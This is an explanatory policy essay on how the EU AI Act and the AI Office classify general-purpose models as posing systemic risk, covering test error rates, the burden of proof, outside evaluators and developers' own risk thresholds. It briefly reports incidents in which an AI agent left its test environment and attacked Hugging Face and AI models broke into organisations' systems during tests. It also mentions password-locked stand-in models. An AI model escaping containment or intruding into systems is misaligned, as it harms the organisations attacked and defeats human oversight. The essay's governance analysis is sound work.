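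The cost of a miss, $M$, is only the harm that the legal duties would have prevented. If a risky model would do €10 billion of damage on average and the duties would prevent a tenth of it, $M$ is €1 billion. If a false alarm costs €50 million in compliance, a miss would be 20 times as costly. If the duties would prevent only a thousandth of the damage, $M$ would be €10 million, and classifying a model would be worthwhile only if it was more than 83% likely to be risky.

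Nobody can supply most of these numbers. To estimate what share of models are risky before testing, a regulator would need a large set of past models with known verdicts, which doesn't exist. If only 1% of models are risky, a model that tests positive has a 7.5% chance of being risky, and one that tests negative has a 0.2% chance. If 30% are risky, those chances rise to 77% and 8.7%. In the 30% case, a regulator who thought a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm should classify every model as posing systemic risk, whatever its test result.

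The 80% catch rate is also guesswork, because measuring it would require models known to be dangerous. Researchers can build stand-ins, such as the password-locked models described earlier, but these may be easier to catch than a truly dangerous model. Measuring the 90% figure would require models known to be safe, which are at least as hard to find. Companies can estimate much of the cost of a false alarm from their spending on evaluations and security. The harms from a miss include rare catastrophes and damage to people's rights, and deciding how much weight to give those is partly a political choice.

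A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two positive results from tests this accurate would raise the chance that the model is risky to 88%. But if the same faulty harness runs both tests, the second result adds very little information.

### Who has to prove what

A law can assign the burden of proof even when nobody can quantify the risk. The AI Act assigns it according to training compute. A general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is classified as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. A model below that threshold is normally left out unless the Commission designates it.

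The process starts with the provider's notification. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to estimate training compute to two significant figures, such as $2.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and to explain how they made the estimate. A provider that claims an exception under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act must supply the evidence, and the guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

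That evidence should include benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, the provider can submit forecasts instead, such as those from scaling laws. The guidelines also advise providers to describe the model's architecture, training data, expected tools and so on. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with $1.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP should find it easier to make its case than one whose model was trained with $10^{26}$. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be unreliable, as shown earlier, and here that unreliability counts against the provider.

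The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it treats them as part of how the provider meets its duties. It rejects Hacker and colleagues' purposive reading on this point, though the Court of Justice could still disagree with the Commission.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to show the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give reasons.

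If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to act first, by designating it. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt the Commission to do this but does not oblige it to. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. If the Commission designates the model, the duties begin when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons", and must wait another six months before asking again if the Commission keeps the designation.

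The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and didn't. In that case, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

These rules can treat two almost identical models in opposite ways. Suppose one took $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train and another $1.1\times10^{25}$, and the evidence about both is equally inconclusive. Only the second is classed as posing systemic risk. Compute is too crude a guide for crossing the threshold to imply a much higher risk, so the difference is better defended on practical grounds. Providers know far more about their models than the Commission does, so it is reasonable to make them produce the evidence, but asking this of every small developer would be excessive.

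Oversight is weakest for models below the threshold, because the Commission has to hear about a dangerous model before it can designate the model. Besides the panel's alerts, the Commission can learn of problems through a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models.

### Whether anyone has used these routes

The European Commission's FAQ gives the threshold as $10^{25}$ FLOP, the figure in the original Act. None of the FAQ, the guidelines or the official online text of Article 52 mentions an amended threshold, an added benchmark, a model designated below the threshold or an accepted rebuttal. This is only weak evidence that there have been none, because these documents are not registers of decisions and the online text covers changes only up to 27 July 2026.

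Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list would show which models have that classification, but it would be less useful for finding accepted rebuttals, because the models they cover would be missing from it.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, because of its search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI reported about 159 million average monthly users of that function in the EU, more than three times the law's threshold. It must now assess the service's systemic risks and pay for a yearly outside audit. These requirements cover some of the harms from wide use that Röttger and colleagues worry about, and the Commission didn't have to decide how capable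 the underlying model is to impose them.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office can demand documents from providers, evaluate their models itself and ask for corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models. The requests followed several incidents that summer. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that an agent running on OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

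Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Other reports apply this figure differently. In October, for example, the Arabic news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing.

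Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about whether they were meeting their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have had a working view of which providers those were. The answers could also help the Office check its classifications, but nothing public suggests that it has changed one as a result.

### Better evidence from outside evaluators

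A regulator can also reduce both kinds of error by improving the tests. If the test in the example caught 95% of risky models instead of 80%, a negative result would leave a 0.6% chance that the model was risky, down from 2.4%. The AI Office spent part of autumn 2026 working out who should do such testing and what access the testers need.

At a workshop in July, the European Commission's AI Office discussed with experts from 19 organisations how to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October with a report on the workshop, says evaluators should know the field they are testing and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. These requirements can conflict, since the people who know a company's models best have often worked for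 it or been paid by it. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

In November, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators might see incident records and models used only internally, or get advance notice of new training methods. This could help because a test score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and an evaluator inside the provider could learn that its engineers get much better results from the model than the official test did.

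The call leaves most practical questions open, including how long evaluators should stay, how to settle disputes over widening an assessment, and when a provider may delay or black out parts of a report. Publication matters because a regulator who sees only the favourable findings could end up worse informed than one who sees none. The call raises the possibility of reports that state what has been removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions.

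Access alone may not be enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as choices. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This seems worth doing, because two companies could both report that they found no problems when one had stopped testing after a day and the other after a month. A regulator who knew only the results would treat them as equally strong evidence.

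### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers also have to decide how to treat a model before they know exactly what it can do. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has separate levels for different dangers, including cyberattacks. Broadly, a model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one rated "Critical" could create new ones.

OpenAI assigns a model a capability level without waiting for proof that the model has reached it. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later.

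This kind of rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because the model gets the higher rating unless tests show that this rating is too high. In the earlier example, a negative result that leaves a 2.4% chance of danger has not ruled the danger out. But if ruling it out means reducing the chance to zero, no test can do that. Someone has to decide how small a chance to ignore, and the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't set that limit. OpenAI's later rating suggests that its caution about Astra was justified, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the rule raises false alarms.

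Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, against separate chemical and biological levels. Levels for specific dangers fit the available evidence better than the EU's single class does, because a good test of biological skills can support a conclusion about biology even if it reveals nothing about hacking. The developer can then choose safeguards for the danger it found. Another advantage of the developers' levels is that, unlike the EU's relative test, they don't depend on what competitors release.

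A company that writes its own risk threshold and runs its own tests has a conflict of interest, because it also profits from the release. Martino Lena adds that providers' criteria are hard to compare, so a regulator can't easily tell whether one company's highest level corresponds to another's. A company that had rated its own model Critical would also struggle to persuade the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. That makes the rating useful evidence, but it also gives companies a reason to give their models lower risk ratings.

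### Regulating developers

Some of these difficulties come from deciding about one model at a time. A law can instead regulate large developers as companies, as Illinois does in SB 315. A regulator can check a company's size or spending more easily than a model's capabilities. Requirements for good security and whistleblower protection also concern the company more than any one model, and they would apply to models the company never releases.

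Placing duties on the developer would avoid some odd results of the present law. In the EU, a provider must already meet the duties for a model it released in September 2025 but has until August 2027 for one it released in July 2025, even if the older model is more dangerous. Under a developer-based approach, the release date would matter less, and so would whether a heavily retrained model counts as a new one.

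The main objection to a threshold based on a company's spending is that it could miss small companies that make dangerous models, such as a specialist in biology or a company that cheaply fine-tunes someone else's model to remove its safeguards. It would also cover large companies' harmless models, though general duties such as security need not cost much more for each extra model. And it would only postpone the original problem, because a regulated developer still has to work out which of its models to test most thoroughly.

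### Regulating uses

Another approach is to regulate what people do with a model, which the AI Act already does alongside its rules for models. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, along with high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An assessor can test a recruitment tool on job applications, under roughly the conditions in which employers will use it, without having to predict how it would perform on unrelated tasks.

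Rules about uses can also cover harms that the systemic-risk class misses. One of Hacker and colleagues' examples is intimate images of people generated without their consent. From 2 December 2026, one of the nine bans applies to AI systems that generate such images, however capable the model is.

Rules about uses are a much worse substitute for model-level classification when the harm comes from criminals than when it comes from ordinary businesses. Someone planning to attack a hospital won't register the model as a high-risk system. Only the developer can keep the weights from being stolen or build in refusals before release, and rules about uses give it little reason to do either.

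### Classifying provisionally

A regulator could also classify every leading model as posing systemic risk at first, then revise the decision as evidence comes in after release. EU law already allows some of this, since the Commission can reopen an accepted rebuttal or reassess a designation. A stronger version would put a new model in the class for a fixed period, such as six months, and remove it if outside evaluators and early users found nothing worrying. This approach suits decisions about capability because some capabilities become clear only after release, as the legislators recognised in Recital 111.

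Six months without a visible incident is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 47% chance of being risky, and a risky model has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in that time. If nothing happens, the chance that it is risky falls only to 44%. The trial period would have to include deliberate testing to provide much evidence. Providers might also object that they can't plan investments around a classification that may change twice a year.

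Provisional classification also assumes that the developer can still act if the classification changes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access or add safeguards, so it makes sense to start with a few vetted users and expand later. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Before an open release, the regulator has to accept a higher rate of false alarms, because finding out later that the model was dangerous would help much less.

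The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 happened during testing, so a review that began only at release would have started after they occurred. To cover such incidents, a provisional classification would have to apply from when a company first lets a model act on its own, even inside the company.
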